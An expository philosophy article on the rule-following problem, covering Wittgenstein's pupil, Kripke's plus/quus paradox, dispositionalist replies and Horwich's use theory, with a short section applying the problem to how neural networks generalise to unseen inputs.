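# Whether a rule or an internal mechanism fixes what a system does in unobserved cases

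## What does it take for a rule to cover cases no one has observed?

The rule-following problem in the philosophy of language and mind is the question of what, if anything, makes it true that a person was following one rule and not another. A rule covers endlessly many cases, but the behaviour of someone who follows it covers only a few. Any finite record of behaviour therefore agrees with many rules, and those rules give different answers in cases that have not come up yet. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the question in the middle of the twentieth century about people who count and speak. It now also arises for neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems, which learn from a finite set of examples and then produce answers to inputs that no one has tried on them.

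In section 185 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a pupil learning to write out series of numbers. At the order "+1" he writes 0, 1, 2, 3, and at the order "+2" he writes 0, 2, 4, 6. He passes exercises and tests up to 1000. When the teacher has him continue "+2" past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil doesn't see what is wrong. He may even point to the series and answer that he went on in the same way. Wittgenstein remarks that going over the old examples again would not help. The pupil got all of those right. Perhaps he naturally understands the order as other people would understand "Add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Wittgenstein compares him to a person who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from fingertip to wrist.

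Philosophers disagree about what the example is meant to show. In *Wittgenstein on Going On*, Ginsborg (2020) distinguishes readers such as Saul Kripke, who think it threatens the ordinary idea of following a rule, from readers such as John McDowell, who think it threatens only a false picture of that idea. Both camps can accept the fact that everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both add-two and the pupil's odd rule, which Ginsborg calls "schmadd-two".

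### Functions, rules and following

A mathematical function pairs each input with exactly one output. Addition, for example, pairs 68 and 57 with 125. Its extension is the complete set of such pairings, each of which is a triple such as (68, 57, 125). Words have extensions too. The extension of "green" is all green things, including those nobody will ever see. Some formulas don't specify a function. Wittgenstein contrasts y = x², which determines a single value of y for any x, with y ≠ x², which excludes only one.

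A rule is a standard that sorts possible steps into those that accord with it and those that don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 by the rule "add-two". Continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule, and continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not. The rule also covers cases no one has observed, since 100,036 comes after 100,034 whether or not anyone ever counts that far. But so does "schmadd-two", a rule that matches add-two for every number the person has written so far and differs later. It is hard to say what ties a person who has written only finitely many numbers to add-two rather than schmadd-two.

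Part of the difficulty is that someone can conform to a rule without following it. He conforms to a rule if his outputs agree with it, and follows it if he produces them because of it. Suppose a pupil writes the series 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding two to the last number he wrote. Ginsborg points out that another pupil could write it by doubling 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 in turn. The two will always write the same numbers, so each conforms to the other's rule without following it. Someone can also follow a rule but fail to conform to it, as when he adds a column of figures and forgets to carry. Long concludes in *Wittgenstein on Rule-Following* that even an infinite record of behaviour would not show which rule the person was following, since the same record could come from following one rule correctly or another incorrectly.

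Wittgenstein doubted that how following a rule feels could explain the word "because" in that definition. In the sections before the pupil's mistake, he lists ways of being guided: a blindfolded person led by the hand, a dancer responding to a partner, a walker keeping to a track across a field. He asks what these experiences have in common and finds no good answer. It can't be concentration, because people often follow a track while thinking about something else. It can't be a show of care either, because he imagines a servant who drops the tea tray with every outward sign of carefulness. So "because of the rule" marks a difference that everyone recognises between the pupil who adds and the pupil who doubles, but it doesn't yet explain what that difference is.

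### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) Kripke, an American philosopher and logician, moved the problem from a pupil's series to ordinary sums. He invented a function called quaddition, or quus, which agrees with addition for small numbers and then stops agreeing. With ⊕ as its sign, the definition, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* reproduces it, runs:

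x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

| Inputs | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 and 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 57 and 1 | 58 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. There are 3,249 sums with both numbers below 57, counting from zero and treating 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as separate sums. If this person has done all of them correctly, their answers fit both plus and quus. But for 68 + 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5.

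The number 57 only keeps the example simple. Real people have added larger numbers, but everyone's sums stop somewhere, and a version of quus can start to differ from addition just beyond that point. The 5 is also arbitrary. Replacing it with 6, 7 or any other number gives another function that fits the same record, so there are infinitely many such functions. Quus is a well-defined function, with one output for every pair of numbers, and its definition fits on two lines. A person could learn it in a minute, though nobody seriously believes that people compute quus when they add, and Kripke calls the suggestion "absolutely wild".

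### Three questions about a new case

Suppose someone asks for 68 + 57 from a person or machine whose record so far contains only sums of numbers below 57. Three questions about this case are easy to confuse.

One question is what the system will output. We can try to predict this, but the simplest way to find out is to ask for the sum. Another question is which rule the system follows, which is about what produces its answers, both old and new. A third is which output would be correct, which is about a standard that the answer may or may not meet.

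What a system outputs, which rule it follows and which answer is correct are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. A tired bookkeeper adding 68 and 57 forgets to carry the one and writes 115. She is still following the rule for addition, and the correct answer is 125. A man who deliberately follows quus, a rule that gives 5 for the same numbers, writes 5 and has made no mistake in applying it. His answer is correct by the rule he follows but wrong by the rule that the person asking had in mind.

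The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between two senses in which "125" is correct. In the arithmetical sense, it is correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anyone thinks or means. In the meta-linguistic sense, it is the correct answer to the written question "68 + 57 = ?" only if "+" stands for addition. Kripke's sceptic, the imaginary opponent who proposes quus, accepts the arithmetic and doubts only whether anything about a speaker makes "+" stand for addition when that speaker uses it.

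### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

When people say that a record "doesn't settle" which rule someone was following, they may mean either of two things. The first is that the evidence is not enough to show which answer is right, though there may be a right answer. Philosophers call this underdetermination. For example, no surviving document records what Julius Caesar ate on the morning he crossed the Rubicon, but a witness could have reported what he ate, or that he ate nothing. The second is indeterminacy, which means that no fact makes one answer right, so more evidence would not help. Shakespeare did not write what Hamlet ate on the morning of his duel, and because Hamlet is fictional, there was no real breakfast to find out about.

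At 1000, the pupil's teacher could not tell from his exercise book whether he was following add-two or schmadd-two, so her evidence underdetermined his rule. Ginsborg observes that this threatens only our knowledge of which rule another person is following, and that he may still be following a definite one. The sceptic makes the stronger claim that the rule is indeterminate. He argues that even if the speaker has a perfect memory and calculates faultlessly, there is no fact about what the speaker meant. It makes sense to question the pupil further or look inside the machine if the rule is merely underdetermined, but if it is indeterminate, none of the facts found by looking inside will settle which rule it is.

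Yablo (2011), in *The Kripkenstein Paradox*, groups this problem with two older ones as paradoxes of extrapolation. David Hume asked in 1739 why the future should resemble the past. Bread has nourished people so far, but, as Henderson reconstructs his argument in *The Problem of Induction*, we can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf won't, and any appeal to past experience already assumes that nature will carry on as before. Nelson Goodman, in the 1950s, asked which resemblance we should expect to continue. He defined "grue" so that it applies to things examined before some time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before t is then both green and grue, so the same observations fit both the prediction that later emeralds will be green and the prediction that they will be blue. Kripke saw that grue could also be used to raise a question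 about meaning. In a passage quoted in Hacking (1993), *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of ‘Grue’*, he asks who is to say that I did not mean grue by "green" in the past, so that I should now apply the word to the sky and not to the grass. Hume and Goodman ask what to expect of bread and emeralds. Someone who already knew the colour of every emerald there will ever be would no longer need to ask what colour to expect, but could still wonder which emeralds the word "green", as he had been using it, was true of.

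### Neural networks

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input, so text or images must first be converted into lists of numbers. The network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. It repeats these steps through a series of layers, and the last layer outputs numbers. The architecture is the plan of which quantities feed into which, and together with the weights it specifies the whole calculation. Large language models, the networks that produce text, have billions of weights.

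Training sets those values; no programmer chooses them one by one. The weights usually start out roughly random. The training program runs the network on examples with known desired outputs, measures how far off the network's output is, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples come from existing text, and the desired output is whatever came next in that text.

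A toy network for sums takes two numbers, a and b, and outputs w₁ × a + w₂ × b, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights. If the weights start at 0.5 and 0.3, the output for 12 and 10 is 9. The correct sum is 22, so training increases both weights. After training on many different sums, both weights settle at 1, and the network outputs a + b.

Suppose the network also has a unit whose value is a − 56 when a is above 56, and 0 otherwise. A third weight, w₃, multiplies that value before it is added to the total. The unit's value is 0 for every sum of whole numbers below 57, so w₃ has no effect on those outputs, and training on those sums alone never changes it. If w₃ starts at 0, the network's output for 68 and 57 is 125. If w₃ starts at −10, the output is 68 + 57 − 120, which is 5. (This second network does not compute quus, because its output for 69 and 57 is −4.) The two networks give the same outputs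 for all 3,249 sums and differ only in the starting value of w₃. This is a very simple case of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner extend its examples one way rather than another.

For this network, 68 + 57 is also out of distribution, the machine-learning term for an input that differs in kind from those used in training. The usual example in arithmetic is longer numbers. An unobserved case need not be out of distribution. If training left out 41 + 8 but included 41 + 7, 40 + 8 and most of their neighbours, 41 + 8 would be unobserved but still the same kind of sum as the sums in training. Whether an input differs enough to count as a different kind is partly a matter of judgement, and 57 + 1 could be classified either way.

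## Why does Kripke's sceptic say that nothing decides between plus and quus?

In the toy network, one number, w₃, determines whether the output for 68 and 57 is 125 or 5. Something in a person's brain presumably determines what she will answer, too. Kripke's sceptic instead asks for a fact that makes plus the function she meant by "+" all along, so that 125 is the answer she should give if she is to go on using the sign as before. He allows any kind of fact, whether it lies in her behaviour, her brain or her private experience, and lets her inspect all three.

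Kripke says an answer to the sceptic must cite a fact that meets two conditions. The fact must pick out plus and exclude quus, and it must show why the speaker is justified in saying "125" rather than just guessing. The sceptic starts by asking what she meant in the past, because the two of them couldn't have the conversation if he began by doubting what words like "plus" mean now. But if nothing made "+" stand for addition up to yesterday, nothing has happened since to make it stand for addition today.

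The philosopher Scott Soames set the argument out in numbered steps in 1997, and Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, reproduces them. Slightly simplified, they run:

1. If there was a fact that the speaker meant addition by "+", then either facts of other kinds about her determined it, or it was a primitive fact, which nothing else determined.
2. No facts of other kinds (her past sums, the procedures she used, her dispositions and so on) determined that she meant addition.
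3. That she meant addition was not a primitive fact.
4. So there was no fact that she meant addition.
5. The same reasoning applies to every speaker, word and time, so no one has ever meant anything by any word.

Steps 1 to 3 entail step 4, so anyone who wants to keep facts about meaning has to deny one of them. Kripke calls the final conclusion "insane and intolerable", and he tries to rescue talk of meaning by appealing to what a community of speakers accepts. But he thinks nobody has found the fact the sceptic asks for. He spends most of his effort on step 2, which he defends by elimination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts at least ten candidates for this fact that he examines, and the argument would fail if he had missed a single good one.

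### Past answers, instructions, experiences and abstract objects

Her past answers are the easiest candidate to dismiss, because all 3,249 of them fit quus as well as plus.

One objection is that people learn to add by learning a general procedure, not by memorising a list of sums, and that she may have given herself directions that rule out quus. Kripke imagines such directions "engraved on my mind as on a slate". To add x and y, she counts out x marbles into one heap and y into another, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. With 68 and 57 marbles, this gives 125. The sceptic replies that it gives 125 only if by "count" she meant count, and perhaps she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. She has never joined heaps that large, so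 everything she has ever called counting was also quounting. She can explain "count" in other words, such as pairing off marbles with numerals in order, but the sceptic can give those words odd meanings too.

Mathematical notation doesn't help her. Two equations define addition, with S standing for "the next number after":

x + 0 = x
x + Sy = S(x + y)

She gets 125 for 68 + 57 by using the second equation 57 times and then the first one once. But the equations hold "for all x and y", and Jackman reports in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that Kripke's sceptic takes "for all x" to have meant "for all x below 57". Every instruction needs an interpretation, and if she puts that interpretation into words, she has given another instruction that needs interpreting.

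She might say that she thought of addition without using words. Colin McGinn objected that Kripke had shown nothing about thoughts. Boghossian replied in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) that the same argument by elimination applies to them. Whatever is in her head when she thinks of addition needs something to make it stand for addition rather than quaddition, and appealing to other thoughts would restart the regress.

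Kripke argues that even if meaning addition had its own feeling, the feeling wouldn't decide between plus and quus. If she got a special kind of headache whenever she thought of the plus sign, she couldn't work out from it whether to say 125 or 5. A mental picture, unlike a headache, represents something, but she still has to apply it. An image of two heaps of marbles sliding together illustrates counting and quounting equally well.

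Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, held that words express senses, which are abstract objects that exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. The sense of "+" would determine the value of addition for all numbers, including those too large for anyone to add in a lifetime. The sceptic can accept this, but if there is a sense for plus, there is also one for quus, and he asks what makes it true that a speaker grasped the sense for plus. Boghossian adds that the speaker can't recognise it by some inner mark, because the two senses differ only in which function they determine and in how they figure in rational belief.

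She may reply, finally, that meaning addition doesn't consist in anything else. It is a basic fact about her. Kripke calls this move "desperate" and complains that it leaves the state mysterious. He gives it about three pages, against about eleven on dispositions, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as one of the two most widely discussed replies to him. Boghossian's own conclusion in 1989 was of this type: there are facts about meaning, and no one can reduce them to facts of another kind. Step 3 is therefore much less secure than the attention Kripke gives it would suggest. (He also considers and rejects the greater simplicity of plus and the workings of a calculating machine.)

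### What she would have answered

None of this answers the reply that most people give first. She had never come across 68 + 57, but if someone had asked her, she would have said "125". She had a disposition to say this even though nobody had asked, just as a sugar cube is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water.

As Boghossian formulates it, the theory that Kripke attacks is an equivalence that holds necessarily. In slightly plainer words:

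S means plus by "+" if and only if, for any two numbers m and n, S is disposed to answer "m + n = ?" with a numeral for their sum.

The condition for meaning quus is the same as the one for meaning plus, except that the quum, the number quus gives, replaces the sum. Someone who would have answered "125" to 68 + 57 fails that condition, so on this theory she did not mean quus as Kripke first defined it. Kripke has three objections to the theory.

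### Finitude, error and justification

The condition covers every pair of numbers, and nobody satisfies it. Suppose someone is asked to add two numbers of three billion digits each. Reading out the first number at one digit a second would take 95 years, so she would die before hearing the whole question. She therefore has no disposition to answer with either the sum or 5. The sceptic can now redefine quus so that it agrees with plus for all numbers small enough for her to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for the rest. Her dispositions fit this new quus just as her past answers fitted the old one. Jackman points out that even two numbers between 1 and 2 would do, if they had enough decimal places.

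Simon Blackburn objected in 1984 that finite things can have infinitely many dispositions. A glass, for example, would break if someone struck it at any of infinitely many points or angles. Boghossian accepts this about the glass, which would break in every one of those cases. But a person would not answer every addition problem.

In 1998, C. B. Martin and John Heil offered another answer to the sceptic. Something can have a disposition that circumstances prevent it from showing. A glass inside thick packing is still fragile, though it would survive a fall. In the same way, they argued, a person can be disposed to add numbers of any size, even those too large for her to take in. Boghossian follows Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird in replying that the packing is outside the glass, while a limited memory and lifespan belong to the person herself. He also asks what makes addition the rule she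 is disposed to apply. If some part of her brain houses the rule, that part will also stop working one day, and what it does until then fits both addition and a quus-like rule.

The objection from error applies even to small numbers. Imagine a woman who regularly forgets to carry from the units column. For 12 + 10 she says 22, and for 68 + 57 she says 115. Every answer she is disposed to give matches a function that takes the sum and subtracts 10 if the units digits add up to 10 or more. According to the dispositional theory, she means this function by "+", so 115 is the right answer. Most people would say that she means addition and keeps getting it wrong. A defender of the theory can't say so, because the theory defines what she means by the answers she would give, including the mistaken ones.

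Kripke's remaining objection is that a disposition concerns what someone will say, while meaning concerns what she should say. The woman who forgets to carry will say 115 when she should say 125. The woman given two enormous numbers will say nothing, although there is exactly one right answer. Even a good adder, who will say 125, can't justify her answer by pointing out that she was always going to give it.

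Philosophers still disagree about how strong this complaint is. Boghossian sets it aside for two reasons. First, it isn't clear that meaning something by a word puts anyone under an obligation, since a "mistake" may just be applying the word to something outside its extension. Second, even if the concept of meaning were normative, the fact it picks out might simply be a fact about dispositions. Similarly, a utilitarian can hold that an act's goodness consists in producing the most happiness without claiming that "good" means "producing the most happiness".

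He replaces the complaint with an argument about explanation. She is disposed to say "125" partly because she means addition. If meaning addition were that disposition, the disposition would have to explain itself, which nothing can do. A dispositionalist might answer that her general disposition to give sums explains her particular disposition to say "125" today, so the argument doesn't look decisive.

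### Ideal conditions

The usual repair is to count only the answers a speaker would give under good conditions, C. On this view, she means plus if, under C, she is disposed to answer every addition question with the sum. The description of C must not mention meaning or correctness, because the theory is supposed to explain both.

This works for occasional slips, since the tired bookkeeper writes 125 after a night's sleep and in a quiet room. It fails for the woman who regularly forgets to carry, because Kripke stipulates that she forgets even when well rested and in pleasant surroundings. We could add to C that she remembers to carry. But addition requires carrying, and the odd function that matches her answers doesn't require it in the units column. Adding that condition therefore assumes that she means plus, which makes the argument circular.

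Boghossian adds that good conditions for arithmetic depend on the creature. He imagines one that does its best arithmetic in noise and harsh light and without sleep. Surely it could mean addition, but not if meaning addition consists in giving sums when rested and undisturbed. This is a reason not to identify meaning addition with any one disposition. Meaning could still depend on dispositions in a looser way, with different ones being relevant in different creatures, and Boghossian agrees that it does.

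For the three-billion-digit numbers, a night's sleep would not be enough, so C has to include a bigger brain and a much longer life. Kripke asks how anyone could know what a person would say after such changes. She might go mad, or start to quadd. She would no doubt give the sum if the changes enabled her to do what she had intended by "+", but the sceptic was asking what she had intended.

Boghossian thinks this proves less than Kripke wanted. Nobody knows yet that a person with an enlarged brain would give the sum, but it might be true, and someone might discover it. He objects instead that this fact would not be about the speaker's own dispositions. A Volkswagen Golf can't overtake a twelve-cylinder Bentley when both are at full speed, even if it could with a Ferrari's power. Similarly, what a far more powerful version of the speaker would say is not one of the speaker's dispositions,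 because a bigger brain would change her and not just her circumstances, as rest does. So an appeal to ideal conditions meets the objection from error only where the errors are slips, and it doesn't meet the objection from finitude. It also doesn't meet Kripke's demand for justification, since it specifies only which answer she would give when rested, not what justifies that answer.

### Warren's single steps

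Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (*Noûs*, 2020) presents the version of dispositionalism that critics now discuss most. Kripke's target is a dispositionalist who needs speakers to be disposed to produce whole sums. According to Båve's *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, Warren, Blackburn and others start instead from simpler tasks, which they treat as the steps by which a speaker can reach the sum of any two numbers.

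School addition shows how this could work. In each column, a person adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, writes down the last digit and carries the 1 if there is one. There are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 such steps. Someone who is disposed to take each of them correctly, and then to move one column to the left, has the dispositions she needs for any sum. Adding the two enormous numbers takes about three billion steps, but each is one of the 200. She will die before she finishes, but she would know what to write in any column. Finitely many dispositions therefore fix a value for every pair of numbers, without our having to imagine her with a bigger brain.

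The sceptic can propose that her rule was to take the ordinary step for the first three billion columns and to write 5 after that. But if other people had worked through three billion columns of a longer sum and handed it to her, she would take the ordinary step in the next column too. To defend his hypothesis, the sceptic has to make it depend on whether she took all the earlier steps herself. He can do so, and she has no disposition to reach such a point unaided. It is still disputed whether dispositions to take each step together settle the answer to a sum she will never finish. Warren's approach requires that they do, and it is at least a better reply to finitude than appealing to an imaginary brain.

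Warren adds three conditions to deal with errors. *Problems for ‘standard’ dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* (Berg, 2025) sets out and criticises them. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with the speaker's general cognitive functioning. A disposition is general if she acts on it in the overwhelming majority of situations of the relevant kind. A judgement is stable if the proportion of different answers approaches zero as the number of her independent attempts grows. She means addition if her disposition to give sums is general and stable across normal situations. In Warren's example, a man forgets to carry the 1 at the 17th step of a problem. This is a mistake in adding because he has a stable, general disposition to carry at that step in normal situations.

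The man at step 17 merely slipped, but the woman who regularly forgets to carry leaves out the 1 in nearly every case. She isn't ill, tired or drunk, and the more often she tries 68 + 57, the more firmly her answers settle on 115. Her disposition to give the odd function's values passes all three tests, so on Warren's account she seems to mean the odd function. Berg makes a similar point with trees. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches may call both "elm" every time, even in broad daylight. By Warren's tests he means elm-or-beech, even if he knows that they are different trees and that "elm" applies to only one of them.

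Warren concedes that his conditions may not exclude every error, and Berg thinks this concession defeats his account. If a speaker's dispositions in normal situations set the standard, those dispositions can't fail to meet it. Without claiming that anyone ought to say 125, Berg argues that meaning divides answers into right and wrong ones, and that Warren assumes this division without saying what creates it. Berg's demand is weaker than Kripke's demand for justification, and harder to dismiss.

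Berg also has a clever argument against the test of stability. "Temporal quus" is the rule of quadding on every prime-numbered attempt and adding on all the others. Someone who always answers 125 breaks this rule on attempts 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. Primes make up 25 of the first 100 numbers, 168 of the first 1,000 and 78,498 of the first million, and their share approaches zero. The proportion of her answers that break the rule therefore also approaches zero, so by the test of stability she means temporal quus as much as she means plus. Warren could reply that plus is the better fit because it fits her answers without exception. That reply seems right for a perfect adder, but it replaces his test with a comparison between functions, and a real adder's answers will fit neither function exactly.

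### All her dispositions together

Jackman thinks that Kripke and his dispositionalist opponents both make the mistake of looking for the particular dispositions that constitute a word's meaning. On his view, a speaker means whatever makes the best overall sense of everything she says and is disposed to say, and any one disposition can be wrong. For example, if she is disposed to call a raccoon "cat" in poor light, that is a mistake because it conflicts with her other dispositions, such as to call the same animal "raccoon" from close by and to deny that cats turn into raccoons as people approach.

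The woman who forgets to carry has plenty of such conflicts. By her method 68 + 2 comes to 60, and she would surely balk at a total smaller than the number she started with. If she counted on 57 places from 68, she would get to 125. If someone pointed to the missing 1, she would probably put it in. All of this supports plus, so Jackman can call her answer of 115 a mistake without first assuming that she means plus. He can also offer a modest kind of justification, on which her answer of "125" is justified if it fits with the rest of her use, even without engraved instructions behind it. If she counted, checked and corrected herself in some consistently odd way, Jackman would conclude that she meant something odd. This is less than Kripke wanted, which was a fact that settles what a speaker should say in each new case, but the sceptic claimed that there was no fact at all.

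Boghossian allows that a speaker's dispositions to check and revise her work may help with error. He denies that they help with numbers too large for her to take in, because she can't check her work on them. Jackman's examples suggest that her dispositions help even there. If she saw two enormous numbers written one above the other with a 5 underneath as their sum, she would say at once that the sum is wrong, so her dispositions exclude the redefined quus. If she were asked to add 1 to a number that ends in 7, she would change the 7 to an 8 without looking at the digits before it, however many there are.

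This line of argument can be taken further than Jackman takes it. Each digit of a sum depends on the two digits above it and on whether a 1 is carried from the right. To find out whether a 1 is carried, someone adding can look right to the nearest column whose digits don't add up to 9. If they add up to 10 or more, a 1 is carried, and if they add up to 8 or less, it isn't. Only 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so she will seldom have to look past the first column or two. She can therefore check almost any single digit of a sum that she could never complete. The exceptions are rare cases in which billions of columns in a row add up to 9. A function that differs from addition only in those cases agrees with every digit she is disposed to write or check.

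### Båve's counterfactuals

Båve agrees with Kripke that error and finitude refute the dispositional analysis of plus. He thinks that requiring a speaker to be disposed to produce sums is like requiring anyone who has the concept of a prime number to be able to tell whether every number is prime. He looks for a much less demanding requirement and works it out for the concept AND rather than for plus.

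Båve's account of AND uses two inferences. From "snow is white and grass is green" one can infer either half, and from the two halves one can infer the whole. On this account, a person possesses AND if and only if she has some concept that meets two conditions for all propositions p and q. The first is that if she considered inferring p, or q, from the compound that this concept makes of them, for a suitable length of time and with no motivating reason against it, she would immediately do so. The second is that if she considered inferring the compound from p and q in the same circumstances, she would immediately do so. A motivating reason is one that moves her, whether good or bad, so a logician who refuses the inference because of an eccentric theory can still have the concept. Since neurons sometimes misfire, Båve requires only that the two conditions be true of her sufficiently often over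 a sufficiently long period.

This meets the objection from error for "and", because the inferences are too simple for anyone to get them regularly wrong. For plus, Båve suggests in passing a similarly simple inference about two groups with no members in common, such as inferring from m cats and n dogs that the number of animals is m + n. The woman who forgets to carry would accept this inference, however badly she does her sums, so she would count as having the concept of addition. But the inference closely resembles the rule about heaps of marbles, and the sceptic will ask what she means by "number". Båve does not discuss rule-following, and he leaves the objection from justification aside because he thinks other philosophers have rebutted it.

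Finitude is a harder problem for Båve than it looks. Some conjunctions are too long for anyone to take in. Båve replies that nobody can consider an inference from such a conjunction, so a thinker's failure to draw it is no counterexample. His account requires that she would draw it in the nearest possible circumstances in which she did consider it, and he accepts this. But in those circumstances she has a mind large enough to hold the conjunction, and Boghossian's point about the Golf seems to apply. Båve is better placed than someone who appeals to ideal conditions for adding, since dropping half of a conjunction takes no calculation, and it is hard to imagine a mind that grasped the whole and couldn't do it. But this may be hard to imagine only because grasping the whole as a conjunction already involves having the concept AND.

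### If only natural facts determine meaning

Soames, who set out the numbered steps, thinks that "determine" has two senses in the argument and that the argument works in neither. In one sense, facts determine what a speaker means only if someone could deduce it from them by reflection alone. Kripke gives good grounds for step 2 in that sense but none for step 3, because a fact that nobody can deduce from others might just resist analysis. In the other sense, facts determine what a speaker means if two speakers alike in all those facts could not differ in what they mean, even if nobody could deduce the meaning. For example, water is H₂O in every possible case, though nobody could have learned this by reflecting on the word. Step 3 is then plausible, but Kripke has given no reason to believe step 2. Paul Horwich makes a similar criticism.

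To avoid this criticism, Boghossian gives up the conclusion that nobody means anything and argues instead that if natural facts alone determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate. Natural facts here are those we can state without mentioning meaning or the content of thoughts. Even in the weaker sense, he argues, the difference between plus and quus must depend on some natural fact, and he finds none for numbers beyond human reach. Evolution doesn't supply one, because natural selection would not have favoured one answer over another for sums that no human could take in. Deferring to experts doesn't help either, because experts are mortal too. He also thinks the problem extends beyond arithmetic. "Dog" applies to every possible dog and to nothing else, which covers infinitely many cases even if the number of actual dogs is finite.

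Boghossian argues against the reply that the natural facts determine plus and that there is no further explanation of how they do it. He uses an example from Stephen Schiffer, in which a photographer says "Stand over there!" and a philosopher claims that these words picked out an area with a perfectly exact boundary that nobody can know. This is hard to believe, because nothing in the photographer's mind or surroundings could have fixed so exact a boundary. Boghossian finds it equally hard to believe that a speaker's dispositions determine the right answer to sums that none of those dispositions cover.

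Boghossian adds that the reply would make it impossible for a human being to mean the redefined quus by a basic symbol. If everyone whose answers fit plus means plus, then a person who means quus must give some answers that don't fit plus. But she can answer only for numbers within her reach, where plus and quus agree. She would have to get quus wrong to mean it, which is absurd. He sees no reason to privilege plus in this way.

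Jackman answers that the difference can show up outside completed sums. A speaker who sees only the first digits of two enormous numbers x and y will agree that x + Sy = S(x + y) without asking how the numbers go on. Someone who meant quus would want to know how large they were. The same argument covers the freak cases, because the speaker doesn't check for long runs of columns that add up to 9 either. The sceptic can reply that she means quus and is careless about size. Jackman would have to say that this description makes worse sense of her, because it attributes to her an error that conflicts with nothing else she is disposed to do. He calls his reply only a start. He also grants that people would find an unsettled extension odder for "plus" than for "table", since few expect there to be an exact number of atoms one can remove before a table stops being a table.

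## Does use fix meaning on the cases met or on all cases?

Boghossian asks how a speaker's dispositions could settle the answer to a sum that none of them cover. Paul Horwich, a philosopher at New York University, thinks a theory of meaning doesn't need to explain this. He agrees with the dispositionalists that what people mean by a word depends on how they are disposed to use it. In his view, Kripke seems to refute them only because Kripke expects too much, namely that someone who knew all about a word's use could work out from it exactly what the word applies to.

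### The law behind a word's use

In *Meaning* (1998), Horwich starts from the everyday idea that people use a word as they do partly because of what it means. He traces this use to a law about which sentences containing the word speakers accept. Together with factors such as speakers' other beliefs, eyesight and aims, the law is supposed to explain everything they do with the word. The word has its meaning because its whole use stems from that one law.

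To accept a sentence is roughly to believe it. But Horwich has to describe acceptance, and the laws themselves, without mentioning meaning, truth or reference, because those are what he wants to explain. Speaks (2008), in *Horwich's use theory of meaning*, lists several of the laws. In slightly plainer words, they are:

| Word | What speakers are disposed to accept |
|---|---|
| red | "That is red", when they have the kind of visual experience that a red surface normally causes |
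| and | "p and q", if they accept "p" and accept "q"; and each of those, if they accept "p and q" |
| true | Provisionally, every sentence of the form "'p' is true if and only if p" |
| water | "x is water if and only if x has the underlying nature of the stuff in our seas, rivers, etc." |

The law for "red" can mention red surfaces, because the colour of a surface is not a fact about language. The law for "and" needs only the two inferences that Båve uses for his concept AND.

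Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore objected that on a theory like this every discovery would change the meaning of some word, since people respond to discoveries by accepting new sentences. Horwich answers, as Katzav (2004) reports in *Horwich on Meaning and Use*, that only the basic law matters to a word's meaning. When people learned that water is H₂O, they began to accept a new sentence, but the law for "water" stayed the same and helps to explain why they accepted it. This answer can also account for errors. The woman who forgets to carry accepts "68 + 57 = 115". If the best explanation of everything she does with "+" is the ordinary law for that sign plus a bad habit about carrying, then she means addition but adds incorrectly.

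People can also understand a word without accepting the theory it comes from. Chemists once believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. A modern chemist who knows this history understands the word without ever accepting that a flask contains any. Horwich therefore makes such laws conditional, so that the chemist is committed to using "phlogiston" as the old theory specifies if she accepts that theory.

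### Two senses of "determine"

Horwich (1995), in *Meaning, Use and Truth*, put Kripke's case against dispositional theories into a short argument. Vignolo (2008), in *Horwich and Miller on Dispositionalist Theories of Meaning*, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Whatever constitutes a word's meaning must determine the word's extension.
2. Speakers' dispositions to use a word do not determine its extension.
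3. So speakers' dispositions do not constitute its meaning.

Horwich thinks "determine" has a different sense in each premise. In the weak sense, a word's meaning determines its extension if any two words with the same meaning must have the same extension. In the strong sense, something determines the extension only if we could read the extension off it. He accepts the first premise in the weak sense and the second in the strong sense, and the conclusion doesn't follow from those two claims.

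In a supermarket, for example, any two packets with the same barcode have the same price, so the barcode determines the price in the weak sense. But nobody could work out the price by studying the bars, so the barcode does not determine it in the strong sense. This does not mean the till uses something other than the barcode.

To read off a word's extension from its use, we would need a single relation that links every word to the things it is true of, and that we can describe without mentioning meaning. If a word's use showed that it stands in this relation to certain things, we could conclude that those things are its extension. "Red" has a plausible candidate, since people are liable to apply the word to a thing when the thing is clearly red. Horwich denies that all words have a relation of this form to what they stand for. According to Katzav, he also denies that we can explain why a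 word's basic law gives it exactly the meaning it has and not a slightly different one. *A Straight Solution to Kripke's Sceptical Paradox*, a chapter of Horwich's *Meaning* (1998), identifies these two demands, for reading off and for explanation, as the central flaw in Kripke's argument.

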